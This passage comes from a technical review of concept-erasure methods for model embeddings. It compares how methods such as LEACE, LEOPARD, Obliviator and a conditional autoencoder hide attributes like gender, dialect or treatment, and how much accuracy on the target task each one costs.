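Gender was the hardest concept to remove with little loss of accuracy, because it is closely linked to profession. MANCE++ brought the gender probe's accuracy down to chance in 3 of the 13 models when profession accuracy was allowed to drop by at most one point, and in 12 when it was allowed to drop by up to five.

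These results depend heavily on the probe. After LEACE, the network's accuracy on gender in Gemma 3 12B was 53.9%, exactly the majority rate, but it rose to 60.6% after the two further directions were removed. Removing directions cannot add information, so the first network must have missed some that was there. Networks that scored at the majority rate in other tests, including those of MANCE++, may also have missed information. The researchers also scored every round on the test data and reported the one with the least leakage within the limit, which makes the figures somewhat optimistic. They describe the figures as measurements with one type of probe, not as a guarantee.

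The other 80 of the paper's 119 settings use photographs of celebrities, represented as vectors by the image model CLIP. Avitan and colleagues erased each of 40 attributes and tracked either the five attributes most correlated with it or the five least correlated. For example, wearing lipstick was one of the attributes tracked for "male", with a correlation of about 0.8. LEACE reduced accuracy by more than one point in 20 of the 40 cases for the most correlated attributes, but in only one of 40 for the least correlated. The drop never exceeded five points.

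### When guarding the concept hides the diagnosis

He and colleagues used chest X-rays to compare how much erasing a concept worsens predictions from linear and nonlinear heads. Hospitals may want to share vectors computed from X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung (the target Y) without learning whether the patient had a chest tube (the concept Z), which is a sign of past treatment. Y and Z are correlated because doctors treat collapsed lungs with chest tubes. In 19,237 images from a New Zealand hospital, 88% of those with a tube also showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without.

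Linear guardedness has an awkward consequence here. Let q be the share of images with a collapsed lung, ρ₁ and ρ₀ the share with a tube among images with and without a collapsed lung, and ν₁ and ν₀ the average edited vectors of those two classes. The covariance between R and Z splits into a part within the classes and a part between them:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(R,Z)=(1-q)\,c_0+q\,c_1+q(1-q)(\rho_1-\rho_0)(\nu_1-\nu_0),$$

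where c₀ and c₁ are the covariances of R with Z within each class. Linear guardedness makes the left side zero. If the diagnosis is still linearly readable from the class averages, ν₁ and ν₀ differ and the last term is not zero. At least one of c₀ and c₁ must then be nonzero to cancel it. A linear probe can therefore detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, even though it cannot do so over all patients together.

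The researchers fitted LEACE on some patients, trained probes for the tube on others and tested them on a third group. The table gives AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. The researchers call the second type of probe an attacker because it represents someone trying to infer a patient's treatment. The attacker is also given the diagnosis, and the score counts only comparisons between patients with the same diagnosis.

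| | Unedited | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear head | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network head | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube within a diagnosis, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube within a diagnosis, better of linear and neural network attackers | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE lowered the linear head's score by 0.176 and the neural network's by 0.021, about an eighth as much. Most of the diagnostic information was still in the vectors, in a nonlinear form that only the neural network could use. Information about the tube also remained in this form, and the stronger attacker could still detect the tube in new patients with a score of 0.771.

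About 73% of the linear head's loss came from comparisons between patients who differed in both diagnosis and tube. The head ranked a patient with a collapsed lung and a tube above one with neither in about 95% of pairs before erasure, but in only 61% after LEACE. For patients with a collapsed lung but no tube, the figure fell only from 89% to 81%. To give patients with and without tubes the same average score, the head has to lower the scores of those with tubes, who are usually the ones with a collapsed lung.

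The researchers' alternative, task-conditional LEACE, deletes the directions c₀ and c₁ of the original vectors and leaves the difference between the diagnoses alone. It does not provide linear guardedness over the whole population, since anyone who can read the diagnosis can use it to guess the tube. But it recovers 76% of the linear head's loss and leaks about as much within each diagnosis as LEACE does.

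The team then repeated the comparison on the celebrity photographs, with 85 pairs of attributes and four image models. Most pairs were only weakly associated, and the losses from LEACE were small. On comparisons between groups, AUROC fell by an average of 0.011 to 0.014 for linear heads and at most 0.0017 for neural networks. In the most strongly associated third of the pairs, the loss for linear heads rose to between 0.031 and 0.039. A formula that uses only measurements from before the edit predicted the linear heads' loss with an average error of about 0.003. Task-conditional LEACE helped only on strongly associated pairs, and its benefit over all pairs was not statistically significant after the team's correction.

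Nonlinear attackers recovered the attributes almost as well after LEACE as before it. On new photographs, linear attackers scored between 0.538 and 0.554 after LEACE, and neural networks scored between 0.863 and 0.903. Avitan and colleagues found much less leakage on photographs from the same collection, where a network beat the majority guess by only about 6 points after LEACE. But the two results use different measures, and when an attribute is rare, a probe can rank photographs well and still rarely beat the majority guess. Avitan and colleagues also trained on only 1,200 photographs per attribute, which limits what a neural network can learn.

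He and colleagues also tested an eraser that subtracts the average difference between groups from each vector according to its label, much as Oracle LEACE does. On the X-rays, this eraser made the tube easier to detect among images with the same diagnosis than it was before editing, raising the neural network's score by 0.066 to 0.142. This fits the earlier finding that erasers that use the label can add information about it. The X-ray evidence comes from one hospital and one pair of attributes, and each test group had only 34 images with a tube but no collapsed lung.

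### Training a network under a linear constraint

All of these experiments edited vectors from networks that were already trained. *LEACE* proposes applying concept scrubbing during training as well, but does not test whether the network would then store the concept nonlinearly. If the network's loss recovered to that of an ordinary network and nonlinear probes could find the concept in its vectors, this would show that it had learned to store the concept in a form that linear erasure does not remove.

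Ravfogel and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to predict professions while training a linear classifier to predict gender from its vectors. At each step, they adjusted BERT to make the classifier's task harder. The resulting model predicted professions with 84.9% accuracy, but a probe could still predict gender from its vectors with 99.2% accuracy. In earlier work on the same kind of training, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) found that a network may learn to defeat the classifier it trains against, even though a new classifier of the same design could still recover the information. This training did not enforce linear guardedness, so gender could remain recoverable without a nonlinear encoding.

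## What independence costs in experiments

Erasers designed for independence usually lower accuracy on the target much more than linear erasure does. On BERT's vectors for the Bias in Bios biographies, refitting a linear head after LEACE left profession accuracy about one point below its original level. Erasers that reduce the accuracy of nonlinear gender probes to within a few points of always guessing the majority gender lower profession accuracy from about 80% to between 51% and 74%. The link between gender and profession is the same for all of these erasers, so it alone cannot explain why some lower accuracy so much more than others.

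### From adversaries to matching distributions

The first methods trained a network against a classifier that was trained to predict the concept from the network's output. Elazar and Goldberg found that a newly trained classifier could still predict the concept. FaRM (2022) replaced the opposing classifier with a measure from rate-distortion theory of how much space a set of vectors fills. It trains a neural network to spread out the vectors within each category, so that no region contains vectors from only one category. KRaM (2023) is a kernel version of the same idea.

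Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) object in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* that both methods learn invertible functions, which become only nearly non-invertible during training. An invertible function preserves all the information a representation holds about the concept, even if it hides that information well.

Their own eraser, LEOPARD, compares the categories' distributions directly. It is an orthogonal projection onto r dimensions, written as UUᵀ, where U has r columns. Training adjusts U to minimize

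$$\gamma\,\lVert U^{\top}U-I\rVert^2+\sum_{i<j}\operatorname{MMD}^2\big(R\mid Z=i,\;R\mid Z=j\big).$$

The first term keeps the columns of U at right angles and of length 1. The second is the maximum mean discrepancy, the squared distance between two categories' average kernel features. For two categories, it is a constant multiple of HSIC, the kernel measure of dependence described earlier. LEOPARD adds up five Gaussian kernels, with widths from one eighth to twice the average distance between vectors, to detect differences at several scales. After training, it replaces UUᵀ with the nearest exact projection.

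Matching distributions in this way does not guarantee equal averages. A cascaded version therefore first removes the difference in averages with an orthogonal form of LEACE, then trains LEOPARD on the remaining dimensions. The table shows the results on BERT's 768-dimensional vectors, where small neural networks predict both gender and profession.

| Eraser | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
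|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| LEOPARD, 10 dimensions kept | 58.8% | 53.4% |
| Cascaded LEOPARD, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Cascaded LEOPARD, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Always guessing the majority | 53.5% | 33.5% |

Cascaded LEOPARD had to delete more than 700 dimensions to bring the gender probe's accuracy within a percentage point of the majority rate. This fits the earlier result that an affine eraser may have to delete at least half of all dimensions just to match two groups' covariances. Part of the lost accuracy therefore comes from using a linear projection.

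A second dataset, DIAL, supports this explanation. It contains tweets labelled for sentiment and dialect, like those in the earlier INLP test, and both labels are evenly split in the version Saillenfest and Lemberger used. FaRM and KRaM, which are nonlinear, lowered a dialect probe's accuracy from 88.0% to 53.7% and sentiment accuracy only from 75.8% to 73.9%. Cascaded LEOPARD lowered them to 57.2% and 70.2%. On GloVe word vectors, however, Cascaded LEOPARD hid gender about as well as FaRM and KRaM did and better preserved agreement with human judgements of word similarity. The correlation with those judgements was 0.70 before erasure, 0.64 after Cascaded LEOPARD, 0.57 after FaRM and 0.58 after KRaM.

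### Pairing vectors across categories

The perfect erasure functions in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* make R independent of the concept by construction. The method first estimates Pᵢ, the probability of each vector within category i. If the categories have the same list of probabilities, it maps each category's vectors one-to-one onto a common set of values.

If the lists differ, the method chooses one distribution Q for the output. Within each category, it assigns vectors to outputs at random, in proportions that reproduce Q. R then follows Q in every category and reveals nothing about the concept. Many assignments reproduce Q, and the method looks for the one with the lowest joint entropy, H_min(Pᵢ, Q), because that one keeps the most information:

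$$I(R;X)=H(X\mid Z)+H(Q)-\sum_i P(Z=i)\,H_{\min}(P_i,Q).$$

Finding the lowest joint entropy exactly is computationally hard, but a greedy algorithm comes within 0.53 bits of it. The candidates for Q are each category's own distribution and the result of a numerical search.

The paper leaves the best choice of Q open, but for finite lists, dividing the probabilities into small enough pieces reaches the full H(X|Z). In the earlier example with vectors a, b, c and d, this keeps 0.91 bits, while using either group's own distribution as Q keeps at most 0.66.

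The paper tested the method on two groups of three-dimensional vectors drawn from finite lists. It measured leakage by how well a classifier could predict the group from R, and remaining information by how well another classifier could identify the original vector. INLP and LEACE kept much of the information but leaked the group. FaRM and KRaM hid the group, but their vectors collapsed into a small region, and the second classifier could recover little from them. Perfect erasure functions leaked nothing, whether or not the two groups had the same list of probabilities. They reached the bound, H(X|Z), when the lists matched but fell short of it when the lists differed.

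Perfect erasure functions succeed here, as the theory guarantees for known, finite distributions. The collapse of FaRM and KRaM is harder to interpret, because vectors that are very close together can still be distinct. These methods may have made some information hard to use without destroying it.

With real vectors, the method has to estimate the probabilities. The paper erased gender from GloVe vectors and religion from GPT-4 embeddings of online comments. Perfect erasure functions leaked less about the erased concept than every other method, but they no longer retained more of the other information. The original vectors were about as hard to reconstruct from their output as from the output of FaRM or KRaM. The paper attributes the lost advantage to errors in the estimated distributions.

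The method also doesn't account for what the vectors mean. Any one-to-one map that matches the probabilities reaches the bound, so a female surgeon's vector may get the same output as a male nurse's. Such an R keeps H(X|Z) bits about the original vector but may predict professions badly.

### Reducing dependence in rounds

Obliviator, by Akbari and colleagues, uses HSIC both to remove the concept and to protect other information. It works in rounds. In round i, a small neural network turns its input Xᵢ into an output Rᵢ, and training minimizes

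$$\operatorname{HSIC}(R_i,Z)-\tau_1\operatorname{HSIC}(R_i,X_i)-\tau_2\operatorname{HSIC}(R_i,X)-\tau_3\operatorname{HSIC}(R_i,Y).$$

The first term penalizes dependence on the concept. The other three reward dependence on the round's input, the original vector and the target, with weights τ₁, τ₂ and τ₃. Without target labels, Obliviator drops the last term.

A second step prepares the input for the next round. Among functions of Rᵢ that have zero covariance with the concept, an eigenvalue calculation finds those that covary most with Xᵢ, X and, if available, Y. Their values become Xᵢ₊₁. The rounds are necessary in practice, because when Akbari and colleagues trained a single network on the same loss, gender accuracy stopped falling before it reached chance, even with four hidden layers.

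Leakage was measured by the best of ten probes (three neural networks and seven support vector machines). In one comparison, BERT was first fine-tuned for the target task, and Obliviator was given the target labels. The best earlier method left a probe 12 points above chance on tweets labelled by whether they mention another user (DIAL-Mention), 13 on tweets labelled by sentiment and 14 on biographies. With frozen BERT and no target labels, the gaps were 12, 9 and 8 points. Obliviator brought the probe down to about chance in all six cases.

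Target labels made the largest difference on the tweets. With labels, Obliviator hid dialect from the probes with little loss of accuracy on mentions or sentiment, but without them, on frozen BERT, the loss was clear. Akbari and colleagues explain that a two-way target accounts for only a small part of the variation in X, so an eraser that only keeps its output close to X may discard the target information. The 28 professions account for more of that variation, and labels helped less at first. They helped more in the later rounds, when the remaining gender information was more closely mixed with profession.

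The comparison of BERT, GPT-2, Llama 3.2 1B and DeepSeek 7B used frozen vectors for the biographies. GPT-2's trade-off was close to BERT's, while Llama's was better. On DeepSeek, with target labels, profession accuracy fell only mildly as gender accuracy approached chance.

Akbari and colleagues also varied how strongly dialect and sentiment were linked. The table shows sentiment accuracy at successive stages of erasure without target labels. The second column is the mutual information between dialect and sentiment in the skewed data, calculated from the proportions. The last column is also calculated.

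| Positive tweets in African American English | I(Z;Y), bits | Unedited | Dialect probe at 75% | Dialect probe at 65% | Dialect probe at 55% | Achievable under independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 75.4% | 75.3% | 74.8% | 74.5% | 75% |
| 60% | 0.03 | 75.6% | 74.7% | 72.9% | 69.6% | 73% |
| 70% | 0.12 | 74.2% | 73.9% | 68.8% | 62.8% | 71% |
| 80% | 0.28 | 72.4% | 70.4% | 64.1% | 57.8% | 69% |

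Hiding dialect lowered accuracy by less than one point when dialect was unrelated to sentiment and by almost 15 points when the two were most strongly linked. The test tweets were probably balanced in every row. If they had been skewed too, the unedited classifier could have used dialect as a clue, and its accuracy would have risen with the skew, as it did in the earlier INLP experiment.

The last column adapts the earlier calculation for INLP to balanced test tweets, taking 75.4% as the accuracy of predictions based on wording alone. The eraser changes enough sentiment predictions to make "positive" equally common in both dialects within the skewed data, and stores only the resulting prediction. At the 80% setting, it changes about 23% of the positive predictions for tweets in African American English and the same share of the negative predictions for the others. The stored prediction is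 independent of dialect in the skewed data and still right for about 69% of balanced test tweets. If the eraser could identify the dialect only 88% of the time, accuracy would be about 68%. Obliviator's 57.8% is more than ten points lower, so independence does not explain most of its loss.

### Rebuilding the vector from R and the concept

Simai and colleagues criticize Obliviator's use of HSIC to preserve information. HSIC depends on the kernel and on the scale of the vectors, whereas mutual information stays the same under every invertible transformation. They prove that two pairs of variables can have the same HSIC but different mutual information. Raising the HSIC between R and X may therefore preserve information that the kernel detects easily rather than as much information as possible. Obliviator normalizes its vectors, which removes the effect of overall scale but does not make the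 two measures equivalent.

Their alternative is a conditional autoencoder. An encoder e turns X into a 512-dimensional R, and a decoder d receives R together with the concept label and tries to rebuild X. Training minimizes

$$\mathbb E\,\lVert X-d(R,Z)\rVert^2+\lambda\operatorname{HSIC}(R,Z).$$

The decoder receives the label directly, so the encoder does not need to store the concept in R, and the second term penalizes storing it there. The method trains the encoder and decoder together, without target labels or an adversary.

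By the theorem behind it, R keeps H(X|Z) bits about X, the upper limit derived earlier, if R is independent of Z and the decoder rebuilds X exactly. An independent R falls short of that limit by H(X|R,Z), which is zero when R and Z determine X.

A further result covers imperfect reconstruction. Suppose X is a one-to-one function of the concept Z and other content U, and that when Z is fixed, any change in X changes the recovered U by at most L times as much. If the mean squared reconstruction error is ε, then U can be recovered from R and Z with a mean squared error of at most L²ε. Neither result guarantees that training makes R independent of Z, because training only lowers an estimate of HSIC on a finite sample.

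To test what is lost when U and the concept are related, Simai and colleagues drew three normal coordinates and made a four-way concept depend on the first to varying degrees. A probe for the concept on R stayed at the 25% chance rate throughout. The two unrelated coordinates remained almost perfectly predictable from R, while the first became gradually harder to predict as the dependence increased. At full dependence, the concept is the quartile of the first coordinate. The variance of the quartile averages is then 0.86 of the coordinate's total variance of 1, so by the earlier squared-error result, no predictor on an independent R could explain more than 14% of that variance.

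On the biographies, the autoencoder did better than Obliviator at similar levels of gender leakage:

| Vectors | Gender accuracy after erasure | Profession accuracy, unedited | Profession accuracy, Obliviator | Profession accuracy, autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | 80.5% | 56% without target labels, 61% with | 74% |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 57% | 84.8% | 50–70% | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | about 63% | 83.4% | 66–74% | 81% |

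On GPT-2, at about 58% gender accuracy, the autoencoder kept 70% and Obliviator kept 56% to 65%. The Llama comparison stops well above the majority rate of 53.7%, so its 81% is not the accuracy left after full erasure. In the DeepSeek row, even the top of Obliviator's range is about 15 points below the unedited accuracy, so the loss is not always as mild as Akbari and colleagues reported. The two papers use different probes, which may explain some of the disagreement.

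The weight λ controls the trade-off. With BERT, values between 0.1 and 0.5 kept profession accuracy at 76% to 77%. At λ = 5, gender accuracy fell to 54.7% and profession accuracy to 72.3%.

One result suggests that R may contain more information about profession than these figures show. The decoder can also use the other gender's label. When Simai and colleagues decoded every BERT biography with the same gender label, a classifier newly trained on the decoded vectors predicted professions with 80.0% accuracy. Because the label was the same for everyone, the decoded vectors depend only on R and cannot contain more information than R does. Either this R retained more gender information than the one in the erasure comparison, or the profession classifier that scored 74% missed information that the decoder made easier to use. The paper does not report the accuracy of a new gender probe trained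 on these decoded vectors, which would distinguish the two explanations.

### How much of the loss independence forces

Akbari and colleagues conclude from the DeepSeek results that the trade-off reflects dependencies a particular model has learned, and not necessarily a link in the real world. This is compatible with the lower bound of I(Z;Y) derived earlier, which holds for any model whose vectors determine the concept, because the bound is a minimum that a model or an eraser can add to.

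The balanced tweets are the clearest case. I(Z;Y) is zero there, so erasure without loss is possible in theory, and Obliviator lost less than one point. On the skewed tweets, I(Z;Y) rises to 0.28 bits and the loss is steeper. Akbari and colleagues attribute the steeper loss to a biased estimate of HSIC, which is right if the aim is independence in a balanced population. Within the skewed sample, however, the dependence is real, so removing it also removes some information about sentiment.

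Calculating I(Z;Y) exactly for the biographies requires the share of women in each profession, but a classifier's answers provide a rough substitute. For each of the 28 professions, Saillenfest and Lemberger took the absolute difference between the share of women and the share of men a classifier assigned to it, then added up the differences. This answer gap was 0.57 for a classifier using unedited BERT vectors, which had 79.5% accuracy. About 28.5% of one group's answers, half the gap, would have to change to match the distribution of the other group's answers.

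This share implies that the mutual information between gender and the predicted profession is at least 0.06 bits and at most about 0.28 bits. The lower bound follows from Pinsker's inequality, which relates differences between distributions to information. Reaching the upper bound would require the mismatched answers to identify gender with certainty and the rest to give no information about it. The true I(Z;Y) may differ because a classifier can overstate or understate the real pattern, but it is clearly above zero, since some professions are mostly female and others mostly male.

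None of the four papers reports log loss on the target, so their results can't test the bound in bits directly. But the answer gap can be used to estimate how much accuracy an independent R could keep. Suppose an eraser stores only the predicted profession and moves each group's distribution of answers halfway towards the other's, which changes about 14% of the answers in each group. The eraser can tell the groups apart because gender can be predicted from BERT's vectors with 99.4% accuracy. R would then be almost exactly independent of gender, and even if every change turned a right answer into a wrong one, accuracy would fall only from 79.5% to about 65%.

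FaRM, KRaM, both versions of Obliviator and cascaded LEOPARD with 50 dimensions all ended below 65% accuracy on BERT, so at least 4 to 14 points of their losses came from the eraser or from the classifier trained on its output. The autoencoder could reach 74% because 65% is a worst case. A better eraser would change the answers that were already most likely to be wrong.

The comparison between models supports Akbari and colleagues on the part of the loss that varies. Before erasure, the answer gap was nearly the same for BERT (0.0204 per profession) and DeepSeek (0.0205). The link between gender and profession was therefore no weaker with DeepSeek, so a smaller loss on its vectors must come from how the model arranges the information or how well the eraser works on it. A more capable model could reduce that part of the loss to zero, but as long as its vectors still reveal gender, it could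 not remove the part that comes from the correlation between gender and profession in the biographies.

### Why probes at chance do not prove independence

All of these comparisons rely on probes, which can miss a concept that is still there, as one did after INLP. In one of Akbari and colleagues' tests, a support vector machine scored about 80% when predicting gender from a single encoder's output, while neural networks did no better than chance because they were unable to learn the information. When the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, the networks did about as well as the support vector machine.

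The answer gap can be used to check independence without a gender probe. If R is independent of gender, every classifier on R gives the same mix of answers for women and men, so the gap must be zero apart from sampling error, which is only about 0.02 with about 100,000 test biographies. After cascaded LEOPARD with 50 dimensions, the gender probe's accuracy was within a point of the majority rate, but the profession classifier's answer gap was still 0.29. Someone who saw only the profession classifier's answers could identify gender 57% of the time, averaged over the two groups, compared with 50% for a blind guess.

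Obliviator's results on the biographies raise the same doubt. Akbari and colleagues report a gap of 0.0147 per profession after erasure on frozen BERT, which sums to 0.41 over all 28 professions. Someone guessing gender from the predicted profession alone could then be right at least 56.6% of the time, compared with 53.7% for always guessing the majority gender. An independent R would not produce this gap, though the gap may come from a stage before erasure was complete. On DIAL-Mention, the gap fell from 0.219 to 0.006, which is much closer to independence.

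Simai and colleagues tested independence directly by computing HSIC between R and the concept on held-out data, then shuffling the concept labels 500 times to see what values chance alone would produce. They repeated the test on 20 separate samples at a 5% significance level, so we would expect about one of the 20 tests to reject independence even if R were independent of the concept.

| Examples per sample | DIAL-Mention, rejections | DIAL-Sentiment, rejections |
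|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 2,000 | 4 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| 5,000 | 13 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

On DIAL-Sentiment, three other types of probe had scored within one point of the majority rate, yet with 5,000 examples the test rejected independence half the time. The remaining dependence is weak as measured by HSIC, which had fallen by a factor of at least 67 from its level in the unedited vectors. For the unedited vectors, the test rejected independence every time with only 1,000 examples. But HSIC can also be small when dependence is strong, if the kernel blurs the scale at which the dependence occurs, as in the earlier example of narrow bands.

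Small leaks matter because the lower bound on excess loss falls by one bit for every bit of leakage. Suppose R reveals gender with certainty for 6% of people and nothing about the rest. If the groups are equally large, R leaks 0.06 bits, but the best possible probe is right only 53% of the time. That leak would reduce the bound to zero if I(Z;Y) for the biographies were 0.06 bits, the low end of the estimate. Probe accuracy three points above chance is therefore not enough to show that an eraser has caused the full excess loss that independence requires.
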